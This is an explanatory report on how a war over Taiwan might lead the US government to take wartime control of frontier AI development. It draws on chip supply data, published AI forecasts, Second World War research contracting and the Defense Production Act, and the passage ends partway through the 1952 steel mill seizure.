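# How a war over Taiwan or another great-power crisis could bring wartime government control of AI development

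## Why a war could put AI development under government control

Under wartime control of industry, a government cites war or emergency to justify directing what firms make, for whom or on what terms. It need not own the firms. Governments directed steel, shipping and aircraft production this way in both world wars, and since about 2024 a number of writers have asked whether they could do the same with artificial intelligence. These writers are mainly concerned with frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

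Factories in Taiwan make most of the specialized chips that AI labs need in huge numbers to train and run their models. Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) report in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this is not a decision to attack. An invasion or blockade would reduce the supply of AI chips while armed forces and intelligence agencies were asking for more AI.

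### Making an AI chip

The leading designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, and Broadcom, which works on Google's chips) are American. They rely on foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. A foundry prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers and cuts these into logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. This takes very precise lithography machines and extremely clean rooms, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. One foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

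Logic dies are useless without memory that can feed them data fast enough, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies. Only three big memory companies remain: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one AI accelerator. Nearly every major AI chip goes through TSMC's version of this step, and a shortage of packaging capacity can hold up production by itself. According to CNAS, such a shortage led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

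Taiwanese firms also do much of the work of building finished accelerators into servers, and a new chip factory in Arizona does not replace them. Sherry Hsiao (2026), writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and names the Taiwanese companies Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec among those that AMD's competing system relies on.

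How dominant Taiwan appears in advanced chipmaking depends on how "advanced" is defined. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), with lower numbers for newer, denser generations. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts everything below 20 nm, and by that definition American factories have more than half of Taiwan's capacity. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports figures from the market researcher TrendForce for 16/14 nm and below, which show a wider gap. The gap is wider still in the 2022 industry-association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

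| Measure | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic capacity below 20 nm, September 2025, wafers a month (OECD) | 1.55 million | under 0.4 million | 0.84 million |
| Share of world capacity at 16/14 nm and below (van Gerven) | 68% | – | 12% |
| Share of logic production below 10 nm, 2022 (Tom's Hardware) | 69% | 31% | none |
| Standard memory capacity, September 2025, wafers a month (OECD) | under 2.3 million | 4.58 million | outside the top five |

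Current AI accelerators are made on processes of 5 nm and below, so the 90 percent figure matters most to an AI lab. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's share of all foundry sales, which include much older kinds of chip, was 70.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

Leading-edge chip production also has almost no spare capacity. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 percent since late that year, partly because the company has put off maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build, or sometimes longer. CNAS concluded that in 2026 chip production overtook electric power as the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing. In peacetime, a buyer who loses one supplier can at least bid for another's output, but in 2026 very little leading-edge output was available.

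The obvious remedy is to build chip factories in America. TSMC already makes 4 nm chips in Arizona and plans to spend $165 billion there. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that, as of August 2025, chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and they thought meaningful American independence was unlikely before 2030. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the factories will make much difference in time, citing shortages of labour and water.

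### Who has forecast state control

The best-known forecast of government involvement is the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Its chapter "The Project" predicts some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalization of the labs. He imagined a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government that the labs would join more or less voluntarily, with Congress paying trillions for chips and power. The trigger he singled out was the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs, and his scenario does not start from Taiwan or require a war.

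By late May 2026, the political part of this prediction had not come true. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found no merger of labs, no trillions from Congress and no use of emergency production law for such a project, although most of the technical forecasts it examined were holding up. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more specific about how the government might take control. In February 2027 the president considers nationalizing OpenBrain, a fictional American lab, but holds off because advisers warn that this would destroy what makes the lab productive. By August the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if America's lead is in danger. The DPA, a US law of 1950, lets the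 president put defence orders first and direct scarce goods. The government would use it to take the data centres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising the lab's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. In the scenario, hawks in Beijing also urge action against Taiwan that month, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

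The scenario also had Beijing begin to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described a milder situation in the middle of that year, in which Chinese labs were private but heavily steered by the state through procurement, licensing and access to compute. The article lists war or an acute crisis around Taiwan among the circumstances in which Beijing would consider harder measures. It does not name Taiwan among its four triggers for Washington, which include military dependence on AI models and a "geopolitical shock". Its examples of such a shock are a Chinese breakthrough, an offshore loophole in the control of compute, and a rival's military use of AI.

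### From a chip shortage to control of the labs

The case for the Taiwan route therefore has to stand on its own feet. It runs in four steps:

1. A crisis makes chips scarce and, at the same time, makes AI militarily urgent.
2. The government responds with emergency powers.
3. Those powers give it effective control of compute, of the labs, or of both.
4. The control outlasts the crisis.

Each step depends on the one before, so the full sequence is less likely than any single step. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance once the previous one had happened (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of all four happening would be 24 percent.

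Scarcity is the best supported part of the argument. It would fail if enough leading-edge production and packaging existed outside Taiwan, or if the crisis ended before stocks ran down. Shortages are also ordinary in this industry. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, lists five since 1994, with causes from an earthquake to a bad forecast by Intel, and thinks the stakes today are different but not necessarily higher. A shortage alone therefore proves little, and much of the argument depends on military urgency. There is some evidence of that urgency. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But a government at war might decide that it needs scarce chips for missiles and radars more than for training the next model, and so take control of compute in order to divert it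 from AI development.

The timing of a war also matters. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the AI race could give China a motive to act. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a lasting lead, cutting off Taiwan's chips would make the race more even, and this motive is strongest before the American factories are ready. War would then come when AI already seemed urgent. They also give reasons to doubt this scenario, since China's economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and Beijing may think talk of AGI is overblown. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the opposite possibility, that a war could start for reasons unconnected with AI, when the technology is at an earlier stage than most forecasts assume, and would probably slow its progress. The state would then have good reason to ration chips but less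 reason to take over a lab.

Whether a government would use emergency powers depends partly on the law. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, argues that the text and history of the Defense Production Act confine it to tangible crises of production and supply, and that President Biden overstepped when he used it in 2023 to make AI developers report to the government. This is a serious objection to using the act as a general AI regulation, but it has much less force in a Taiwan war, which would be the kind of supply crisis the brief says the act covers. A more likely reason for the government not to use these powers is that it may not need them. If labs and cloud companies offer what it asks for, as many firms do when a war begins, the government can leave the powers unused and keep working with them through contracts.

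The government could use its legal powers to control compute more easily than labs, because compute is physical. Chips sit in a small number of large buildings, and whoever decides where they go decides who can train a large model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that Washington might effectively ban frontier training outside a government project, without nationalizing any company, by using the DPA to direct the supply of computing resources. Even an ordinary trade rule can shift production. In March 2026, according to CNAS, Nvidia switched TSMC capacity from a chip meant for China to its newest chip because it was unclear whether Washington would allow the sales.

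A lab is harder to control because much of its value is know-how that staff carry in their heads, and researchers can resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026) weighs this tacit knowledge against the state's power to coerce. The Cairo Review makes the same point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Borders also limit government control, since an American order binds Nvidia but cannot make a factory in Taiwan or South Korea produce anything, especially during a war.

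Government control of AI might outlast the crisis. The claim that government power grows in an emergency and only partly recedes afterwards is known as the ratchet effect. Aschenbrenner expected something like this for AI, with the government keeping military uses while companies went back to developing civilian ones, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. An expiry date in the law could end the controls, and so could a recovery in supply, because rationing loses its purpose once there are enough chips. Access that intelligence agencies have built into their daily work would probably be harder to withdraw.

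### A scale of control

"Government control" can mean very different things, and much of the argument about nationalization is about which one a writer means. The scale below ranks them from least to most intrusive by what the firm can still decide.

| Level | What the government does | What the firm still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred customer | Buys on negotiated terms, perhaps with early access | Whether to sell, and on what conditions |
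| Priority order | Places an order that the firm must accept and fill before others | What to do with the remaining capacity |
| Allocation | Divides a scarce material, service or facility among users | How to use the share it receives |
| Imposed contract terms | Dictates price, permitted uses or safeguards | How to run the business within those terms |
| Requisition | Takes property or its use, normally with compensation | What to do with whatever is left |
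| Ownership | Takes over the company or its assets | Only what the new owner permits |

A government can skip levels or work at several at once, and one measure can affect firms differently. Under the plan in *AI 2027*, the government requisitions data centres from some companies and gives them to another, which benefits. Aschenbrenner's project begins as defence contracting, near the top of the table, and moves towards imposed terms as the security rules tighten.

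A government can hold shares in a company without controlling it. The US government holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and R&D World reported that in June 2026 Trump said his team would "look into" a public stake in AI companies. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest of them, payable in stock. A minority stake gives the state a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but it can leave a firm freer than a single priority order does, so only a controlling stake belongs at the ownership level. The popular phrase "soft nationalization" blurs the distinction between shareholding and control. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses it for equity stakes and profit-sharing, whereas the essay *Soft Nationalization* uses it to mean a gradual build-up of government influence over labs with no change of owner.

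We can compare cases as different as a 1940s weapons programme, a car-chip shortage and a hypothetical blockade by asking four questions about each. Did a war, a shortage or a quarrel with one firm trigger the government's action? Which power did the government use, and at what level of the scale? Did the firms comply, bargain, sue or move their business elsewhere? How long did the control last, including anything that remained in law or contracts after the emergency? We can answer all four from the record for past cases, but the answers for a war over Taiwan are forecasts, which are only as good as the statutes, plans and war games behind them.

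## Mobilizing science by contract in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US government steered much of the country's research without taking over the laboratories. It paid universities and companies to work on military problems with their own staff, mostly in their own buildings. By 1944 the government was funding three-quarters of American scientific research, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. This arrangement is close to the least intrusive level on the scale of control, where the government is a preferred customer, so it is a good test of how much a state at war can get without compelling anyone.

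The engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took the idea to President Roosevelt in June 1940, as Germany was overrunning France. Bush and his allies expected the war to reach the United States and thought its armed forces badly needed new weapons. Roosevelt agreed after a 15-minute meeting, according to Tufts Now (2025), the news site of Bush's old university. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) began work within weeks. Its eight members were Bush, the presidents of MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the patent commissioner, and one representative each from the army and navy.

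A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also ran. OSRD added medical research, did more development work, and got its money from Congress instead of the president's discretionary fund. Both bodies were set up in expectation of war, so Bush had almost 18 months to build an organization before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in December 1941.

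The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat reconstruct how the system worked in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022). They draw heavily on *Organizing Scientific Research for War*, a 1948 history by Irvin Stewart, who had been the committee's secretary. They warn that insiders' accounts may not be fully objective, because the writers had their own policy aims.

### From a military problem to a contract

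The committee decided at the outset to contract out research rather than hire scientists into government laboratories. A project often began when civilian specialists in one of the committee's sections met officers who knew a problem from the field. The section drafted a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, and the likely cost and duration. The full committee voted on proposals every week. Bush made the final decision and could approve an urgent request immediately.

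Review could take less than a week. A letter of intent then allowed the contractor to start work, usually weeks or months before anyone signed a contract, and sometimes much longer. In February 1942, a Caltech group had done three-quarters of the work on an oxygen meter on the basis of a letter Bush had sent the previous July, and it was still waiting for its $4,250 contract.

The research divisions chose the contractors. In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities' staff and equipment, and officials came to call the resulting list "the Bible". *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) gives the criteria for choosing from it. Officials looked first for whoever could deliver outstanding results fastest, which favoured institutions that needed few new people or buildings. If a device might go into mass production, they avoided areas already short of labour. They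 spread the work around where they could, and considered cost only when other things were equal. For medical research, laboratories instead submitted their own proposals, and panels of outside experts graded them.

The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date. It did not promise a working device, and the government did not prescribe a method. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that the government would extend them if the work progressed well. Bush therefore exercised control mainly by choosing the problems and deciding which contracts to renew.

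OSRD worked on the principle that contractors should neither gain nor lose, so it paid for overhead, meaning a project's share of buildings, administration and other running costs. At first the committee paid universities an extra 50 percent of their labour costs and companies an extra 100 percent, and it later refined both rates. When OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much for overhead, 40 percent had broken even and 10 percent had lost money.

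Contractors also had to accept secrecy. Divisions working on related problems could share members but could pass on only the information a job required. This could slow research that depended on combining results. Gross and Sampat mention poor exchange of information between British and American teams as one possible reason the effort to make synthetic penicillin failed.

According to Gross and Sampat, OSRD had spent over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts by mid-1946. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third. The money was highly concentrated, with ten universities receiving 61.5 percent and ten companies 12.5 percent. MIT alone received 23.1 percent, while Western Electric, the largest industrial contractor, received 3.3 percent.

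MIT, Caltech and Harvard were the three largest contractors, with 46 percent of the money between them, and each had a member on the committee that recommended the contracts. The committee expected criticism for this concentration and accepted it for the sake of speed. If executives of a few AI labs sat on a similar committee today, their competitors would have good reason to complain.

The contracts were voluntary, but the government controlled much of the wartime economy around them. OSRD ranked its projects for access to scarce materials and elite scientists, and one of its offices handled draft deferments for contractors' employees. The War Production Board, which controlled industrial materials, helped penicillin makers get equipment. A laboratory that took on war research could thus get supplies and keep staff that money alone would not have secured. It is hard to know how well the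 contracts would have worked without these advantages.

### Who owned the inventions

The committee's first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own any resulting patents, and several companies refused to sign. Stewart explained that they objected to putting their best people, at cost, onto work that was often close to their own research, when the government could then license the results to their competitors and refuse a licence to the company that had done the work.

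After long negotiations, the committee drafted a second clause, called the "long form", and kept a version of the original, the "short form", for work in which the government had a larger stake.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| First claim to a patent | The contractor | The government |
| What the other party got | A permanent, royalty-free government licence for military and defence uses | Whatever rights the government chose to grant |
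| Where OSRD used it | Most industrial contracts | Large university laboratories, medical research and, later, atomic fission |

The committee wanted a licence covering all government uses, not only defence, but failed to get one. So even with a war approaching, companies could hold out for better terms and get them. Some New Deal Democrats disliked letting firms own the results of publicly funded research. Bush replied that firms would not take part otherwise, and that a free licence was enough for the war.

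The terms could also tighten after a contract was signed. Contracts for research on atomic fission began on the long form, which gave the patents to the contractors. Once it became clear that the work might lead to a bomb, Roosevelt told Bush to secure the patents for the government. All the contractors agreed to switch to the short form, and the change was in effect retroactive. This may be the most relevant episode in OSRD's history for AI, because an AI lab could also sign a contract before anyone knew how powerful its work would become.

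Drug companies kept more distance from OSRD. Many of those that joined the search for malaria treatments never signed a formal contract, perhaps because medical contracts used the short form. Instead, they supplied compounds in confidence, and officials argued throughout the war about how much of this information to share. For synthetic penicillin, OSRD gave companies contracts with little or no money to get competitors to exchange information. It secured protection from antitrust law for the firms and kept the right to make them license patents to one another at a reasonable royalty.

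### The Radiation Laboratory

OSRD's largest project was radar, which detects ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Scientists understood the principle before the war but lacked a source powerful enough to make radar work well at very short wavelengths. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission led by Henry Tizard brought such a source, the cavity magnetron, to the United States. In October the NDRC's microwave committee voted to set up a laboratory at MIT, which had a few microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport.

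Work started on 10 November 1940, several months before the NDRC and MIT had a final contract. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, ran the laboratory. The NDRC named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise what it did. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists. By January 1941 they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the army asked them for experimental sets to put in aircraft.

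The laboratory made small batches itself and left large-scale production to companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Its leaders had thought they could simply hand over working models, but few companies could make the parts, and those that could were busy with other war orders. Over time, manufacturers began sending engineers to MIT to learn about each device, and researchers began going to the factory with their designs. Other staff went to military bases and to the front to install equipment and train operators.

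At its peak the laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff. When someone proposed dividing its work among several universities, the NDRC refused because it believed a split would harm efficiency and complicate security. It did move one fairly separate task, jamming enemy radar, to a new laboratory at Harvard in 1942. OSRD's radar programme came to 183 contracts worth $156.9 million, and MIT received about 65 percent of the money. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

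Unlike most of the laboratories that OSRD hired, the Radiation Laboratory was created for the war. MIT ran it, while the government paid for it and normally took the patents. It closed on 31 December 1945, four months after Japan's surrender. Its staff recorded what they had learned in a series of 28 technical books, and MIT continued related research in new laboratories. The laboratory was probably easy to close because, unlike a present-day AI company, it had no commercial customers or shareholders, and many of its scientists had university careers to return to.

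### What the contracts left behind

OSRD research produced nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents. To find out whether it had lasting effects, Gross and Sampat matched OSRD's contract records with data on US and foreign patents, then compared the counties and fields of technology that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received little. Counties with more OSRD contracts had already been more inventive before the war, so Gross and Sampat compared trends over time rather than simple patent counts. Gross argued in an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024) that these counties' lead had not been growing before the war.

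NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) summarizes the results, which come from a 2020 draft. Patenting in the heavily funded counties and fields surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then began a long period of growth. By 1970, US patenting in the fields that OSRD had supported was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. In communications and electronics manufacturing, a doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 percent higher employment in the 1970s. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, annual patents also roughly doubled around the end of the war, dropped back, and then climbed, while those of other Massachusetts counties stayed fairly stable.

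We find the general pattern convincing, but it is less clear how much of it the wartime contracts caused. Growth was concentrated in counties that already patented heavily in the same fields, so OSRD seems to have strengthened existing centres rather than created new ones. The places that did well also acquired federally funded research centres after the war, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the first contracts from that of later money. Patents also miss inventions that stayed secret. Sampat himself warned against generalizing from such an unusual shock and noted that such spending can widen the gap between regions.

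### Why Bush closed the agency

Bush wanted to close OSRD despite its success. He distrusted official direction of research outside a war, and he wanted the government to support basic research in peacetime while scientists chose their own topics. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, his report to the president, Bush (1945) urged caution in "carrying over the methods which work in wartime" to peace and proposed a single new agency to fund basic science. He may also have had a tactical motive. The encyclopedia entry on *Office of Scientific Research and Development* states that he overrode opposition to the closure inside OSRD because he hoped it would make the need for a peacetime agency more obvious.

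The armed forces wanted to keep their scientists. In September 1944 a committee under a senior War Production Board official recommended finding a way to keep leading scientists interested in military research after OSRD closed, according to a volume from the National Academies Press. One result was the Research Board for National Security, with 20 civilians and 20 officers. TIME said the board was meant to prevent a letdown in weapons research until Congress created a permanent agency.

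Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. While it argued over the foundation, other agencies divided up OSRD's work. The Office of Naval Research took over research contracts, the National Institutes of Health inherited the medical programme, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took charge of nuclear research. TIME reported during this period that many scientists feared a military takeover of American science, as the army and navy kept signing contracts with universities. *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman, 1947) abolished the agency effective 31 December 1947 and transferred its remaining staff, contracts and funds to the National Military Establishment, the forerunner of the Defense Department.

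Bush's plan partly failed. OSRD closed two years after the war, but the agencies that then dominated research funding had missions of their own, and the largest belonged to the military. Several kept OSRD's methods, including its payments for overhead and its patent policies. The result was a mild ratchet effect. The government remained the laboratories' largest customer in many fields, and universities came to depend on its money, but the government kept no power to command laboratories because OSRD had never had much.

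### Whether the model would work for AI

Politicians and officials have often invoked wartime science as a model for new technology. Gross and Sampat cite a 2020 House Armed Services Committee report that did so for AI, and complain that people who make this comparison are usually thinking of the Manhattan Project, the army programme that built the atomic bomb. OSRD is a better guide to what a government might do with private AI labs. Aschenbrenner's more or less voluntary joint venture is closer to OSRD than to the Manhattan Project.

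Parts of OSRD's contract system would transfer well to AI. Frontier AI labs already have the staff and equipment, which is what Bush's officials looked for first. A contract that pays for effort rather than a finished product suits research whose results nobody can predict. Most radar research stayed at MIT because the parts of a radar system had to work together, whereas chemists in many places could test malaria drugs separately. Training a frontier model is more like the radar work, which suggests concentrating it, but the government could divide the job of adapting existing models to particular military tasks among many contractors, as it did with the drug programme.

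Money would give the government much less influence than it gave Bush. Before 1940 there was little federal funding for outside research except in agriculture, and OSRD spent between ten and a hundred times what the whole government had been investing in research. Today AI companies can raise very large sums privately. OSRD's entire wartime budget, in 2022 dollars, is just over a twentieth of what TSMC plans to spend on its factories in Arizona. In a chip shortage, compute would be a stronger inducement than money, especially if the government was using the Defense Production Act to allocate it. A lab that signed a contract to keep its chips would have little real choice, even though the contract was formally voluntary.

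In a 2010 article, David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued that the Manhattan Project was a poor model for climate research because it had a single government customer, while climate technology has countless private users. Gross and Sampat, who discuss the article, think OSRD fits such problems somewhat better because it served several armed services and Allied governments, but they accept most of the objection. The objection also applies to AI. The armed forces were the main buyers of radar and decided how to use it, whereas a frontier lab sells the same model to businesses and individuals around the world, some of them in countries that might stay neutral in a war over Taiwan. The lab could not easily put its best researchers on military work, or keep that work secret, without affecting its ordinary products.

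Patent terms only partly settle who would control the results. Under something like the long form, a lab would keep its model and the government would get a permanent licence for defence uses. But a patent describes an invention well enough for any competent manufacturer to build it. To use an AI model, the government would need a copy of the trained model, the chips to run it and probably the help of the people who made it, so a contract would have to cover all of these.

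The lab might also want to limit what the armed forces do with the model. Bush's hardest bargaining with companies was over ownership, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was over permitted uses. OSRD's contracts offer little guidance on such disputes. Their patent clauses didn't need to cover them, because a firm that licensed a radar patent to the government had no continuing role in how the equipment worked. An AI lab does have that role when it runs and updates a model.

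Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Bush had the NDRC running well before the United States was at war, and he could draw on decades of basic research. A crisis over Taiwan might leave only weeks to prepare. The COVID-19 pandemic also left little time. The US vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, successfully used wartime methods such as backing several candidates at once and building factories before trials had finished, but existing agencies such as the National Institutes of Health were slower to redirect their research to the new disease. Gross and Sampat suggest preparing emergency contracts in advance, or an agency that the government could activate in a crisis. Without such preparation, a government in a hurry would be more likely to use its existing legal powers.

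## Korean War mobilization and the powers that stayed

Most of the emergency powers an American president could use on industry today date from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the United States had dropped nearly all its Second World War economic controls. Shoppers and companies that remembered wartime shortages rushed to stock up, and prices rose as the armed forces began placing large orders again. On 19 July President Truman asked Congress for power to put defence orders first, divide up scarce materials, requisition supplies and help finance new factories. He did not ask for general price and wage controls, but Congress included them. Truman signed the Defense Production Act on 8 September, 75 days after the invasion.

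OSRD had relied on contracts that a laboratory could refuse. Under the new act, the government could compel a firm to serve it but still had to pay the firm. The act began with seven titles, or parts, and three remain, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

| Title | What the government could do | Status |
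|---|---|---|
| I. Priorities and allocations | Make firms fill defence orders first; divide scarce materials among users | In force |
| II. Requisition | Take equipment, supplies and materials, with compensation | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III. Expansion of supply | Lend money, guarantee loans and promise purchases to increase production | In force |
| IV. Prices and wages | Set ceilings on both | Lapsed in 1953 |
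| V. Labour disputes | Set up special procedures for settling them | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI. Credit | Restrict consumer and housing loans | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII. General provisions | Collect information from firms; sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors | In force |

The requisition title came closest to letting the government take over a business. The president could use it if the defence need was immediate, no other source of supply would do, and attempts to get the property on fair terms had failed. An owner who thought the government's price too low could take 75 percent of it and sue for the rest. In 1951 Congress added a power to condemn land and buildings through the courts. These powers covered only property, so nothing in the title would have obliged a firm's engineers to keep working under government ownership.

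Under the expansion title, the government used loans and purchase guarantees to help double American aluminium capacity in the 1950s and start a titanium industry.

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and began lifting price and wage controls within weeks, before the armistice in July. The powers that Congress let lapse that year had affected people's pay, shopping and mortgages, or had threatened owners with the loss of their property. Priority orders and the expansion title survived. The orders mostly affected firms with defence work, and the expansion title gave companies money, so fewer people had reason to campaign against either. Emergency powers over AI could follow a similar pattern, because voters would notice if the government rationed their access to chatbots, but few would notice if the Pentagon kept priority access to a data centre.

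### Dividing up steel, copper and aluminium

Mobilization was fairly modest until November 1950, when China entered the war in force and drove American and allied troops back down the peninsula. On 16 December Truman proclaimed a national emergency and created the Office of Defense Mobilization, headed by Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson could direct every department on production, procurement, labour and prices, and some journalists called him a co-president. His own office stayed small. A separate agency, the Defense Production Administration, decided how much material each programme would get, while the National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the rules and dealt with firms.

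The National Production Authority had started in the autumn of 1950 with a single priority rating, DO, for defence orders. Mills had to fill rated orders first, but nothing limited how many orders could carry the rating. If agencies issued more rated orders than the mills could fill, the rating no longer settled which of them to fill first. The War Production Board had run into this problem in 1942. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a board official, responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, under which officials rationed quantities of metal as well as ranking orders. Truman's officials revived the plan on 1 July 1951.

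It covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon or machine contained at least one of them, so by dividing the three metals officials could steer most of manufacturing without writing rules for thousands of separate products. The plan ran in quarterly rounds:

1. Claimant agencies estimated how much of each metal their programmes would need. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were claimants, and so were agencies that represented civilian needs such as electric power, oil and farming.
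2. The Defense Production Administration compared the total with what the mills could produce, and cut the requests until they fitted.
3. Each claimant divided its share among its main contractors and gave each of them a numbered allotment.
4. A contractor kept the metal it needed and passed the rest of the allotment to its subcontractors, who could do the same with their own suppliers.
5. Each firm quoted its allotment number when it ordered from a mill, and the mill had to accept the order, up to the limit of its scheduled output.

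Suppose, in an invented example, that the mills could ship 100 units of steel in a quarter. The Defense Department asks for 30, the atomic programme for 5, power and oil for 35, and all other civilian users for 60, which comes to 130. Officials approve the two military requests in full, then cut power and oil to 28 and other civilian users to 37 to bring the total down to 100. The Defense Department allots 2 of its 30 units to a tank manufacturer, which uses 1.2 for hulls and passes 0.8 to the firms that make its engines and guns. Together, the manufacturer and its suppliers can't claim more than those 2 units, however many firms are in the chain.

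Makers of standard goods such as pumps and electric motors had too many customers for anyone to trace each piece of metal back to a programme, so the National Production Authority allotted metal to them directly.

The plan depended on good estimates. An agency had to know how much copper went into a radar set months before anyone built it, and every claimant had a reason to ask for more than it needed. A similar plan for AI would be simpler in one way, because it would cover few products and nearly all leading-edge chips come from a few factories. Officials could count wafers, memory stacks and packaging slots much as their predecessors counted tons. But most advanced chips come from Taiwan, whereas American mills made nearly all the steel the country used in 1951. If a war cut off Taiwan's supply, the government would mainly divide up existing stocks, the output of the Arizona factories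 and whatever South Korea could still ship.

### From allotments to DO and DX ratings

The Controlled Materials Plan ended on 30 June 1953. A reduced version, the Defense Materials System, kept reserving metals for military orders until the Commerce Department replaced it with the Defense Priorities and Allocations System in 1984. The government still uses this system most often for priority orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them routine.

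A valid rated order must include a rating, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized official or manager, and a statement that the buyer is placing it under the regulation. DO-rated orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX-rated orders take precedence over both. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a programme for DX. If two orders have the same rating and the firm cannot fill both on time, the one with the earlier delivery date comes first.

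Suppose the army orders radar sets with the rating DO-A7 (A7 is the code for electronic and communications equipment). The radar company must put the same rating on its order for circuit boards, the board maker must put it on its order for chips, and so on down the chain, so officials do not need to know who the suppliers are. Each firm must delay unrated work if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date, and it may not charge rated customers more than others. A firm can turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its normal terms of sale. If it cannot meet the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

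The fine is trivial for a company like Nvidia, but the prison term isn't. The law also protects firms that obey from liability for damages if a rated order makes them deliver late to a commercial customer. For a cloud company with contracts to supply computing to many AI developers, this protection may matter more than the penalty.

The allocation half of the regulation comes more directly from the Controlled Materials Plan. Its provisions let the Commerce Department order a firm to set aside capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived, direct it to take or avoid a particular action, or limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose. The government has used these powers far less than ratings since the 1950s, so much less is known about how firms would respond to them.

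### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

The largest legal fight of the Korean mobilization began as a dispute over pay. The steelworkers' contracts ran out at the end of 1951, and in March 1952 a federal wage board recommended a raise. The steel companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices by much more than its price controllers thought justified. Wilson, who sided with the companies on prices, resigned. The union had put off its strike for more than three months at Truman's request, and now set it for 9 April.

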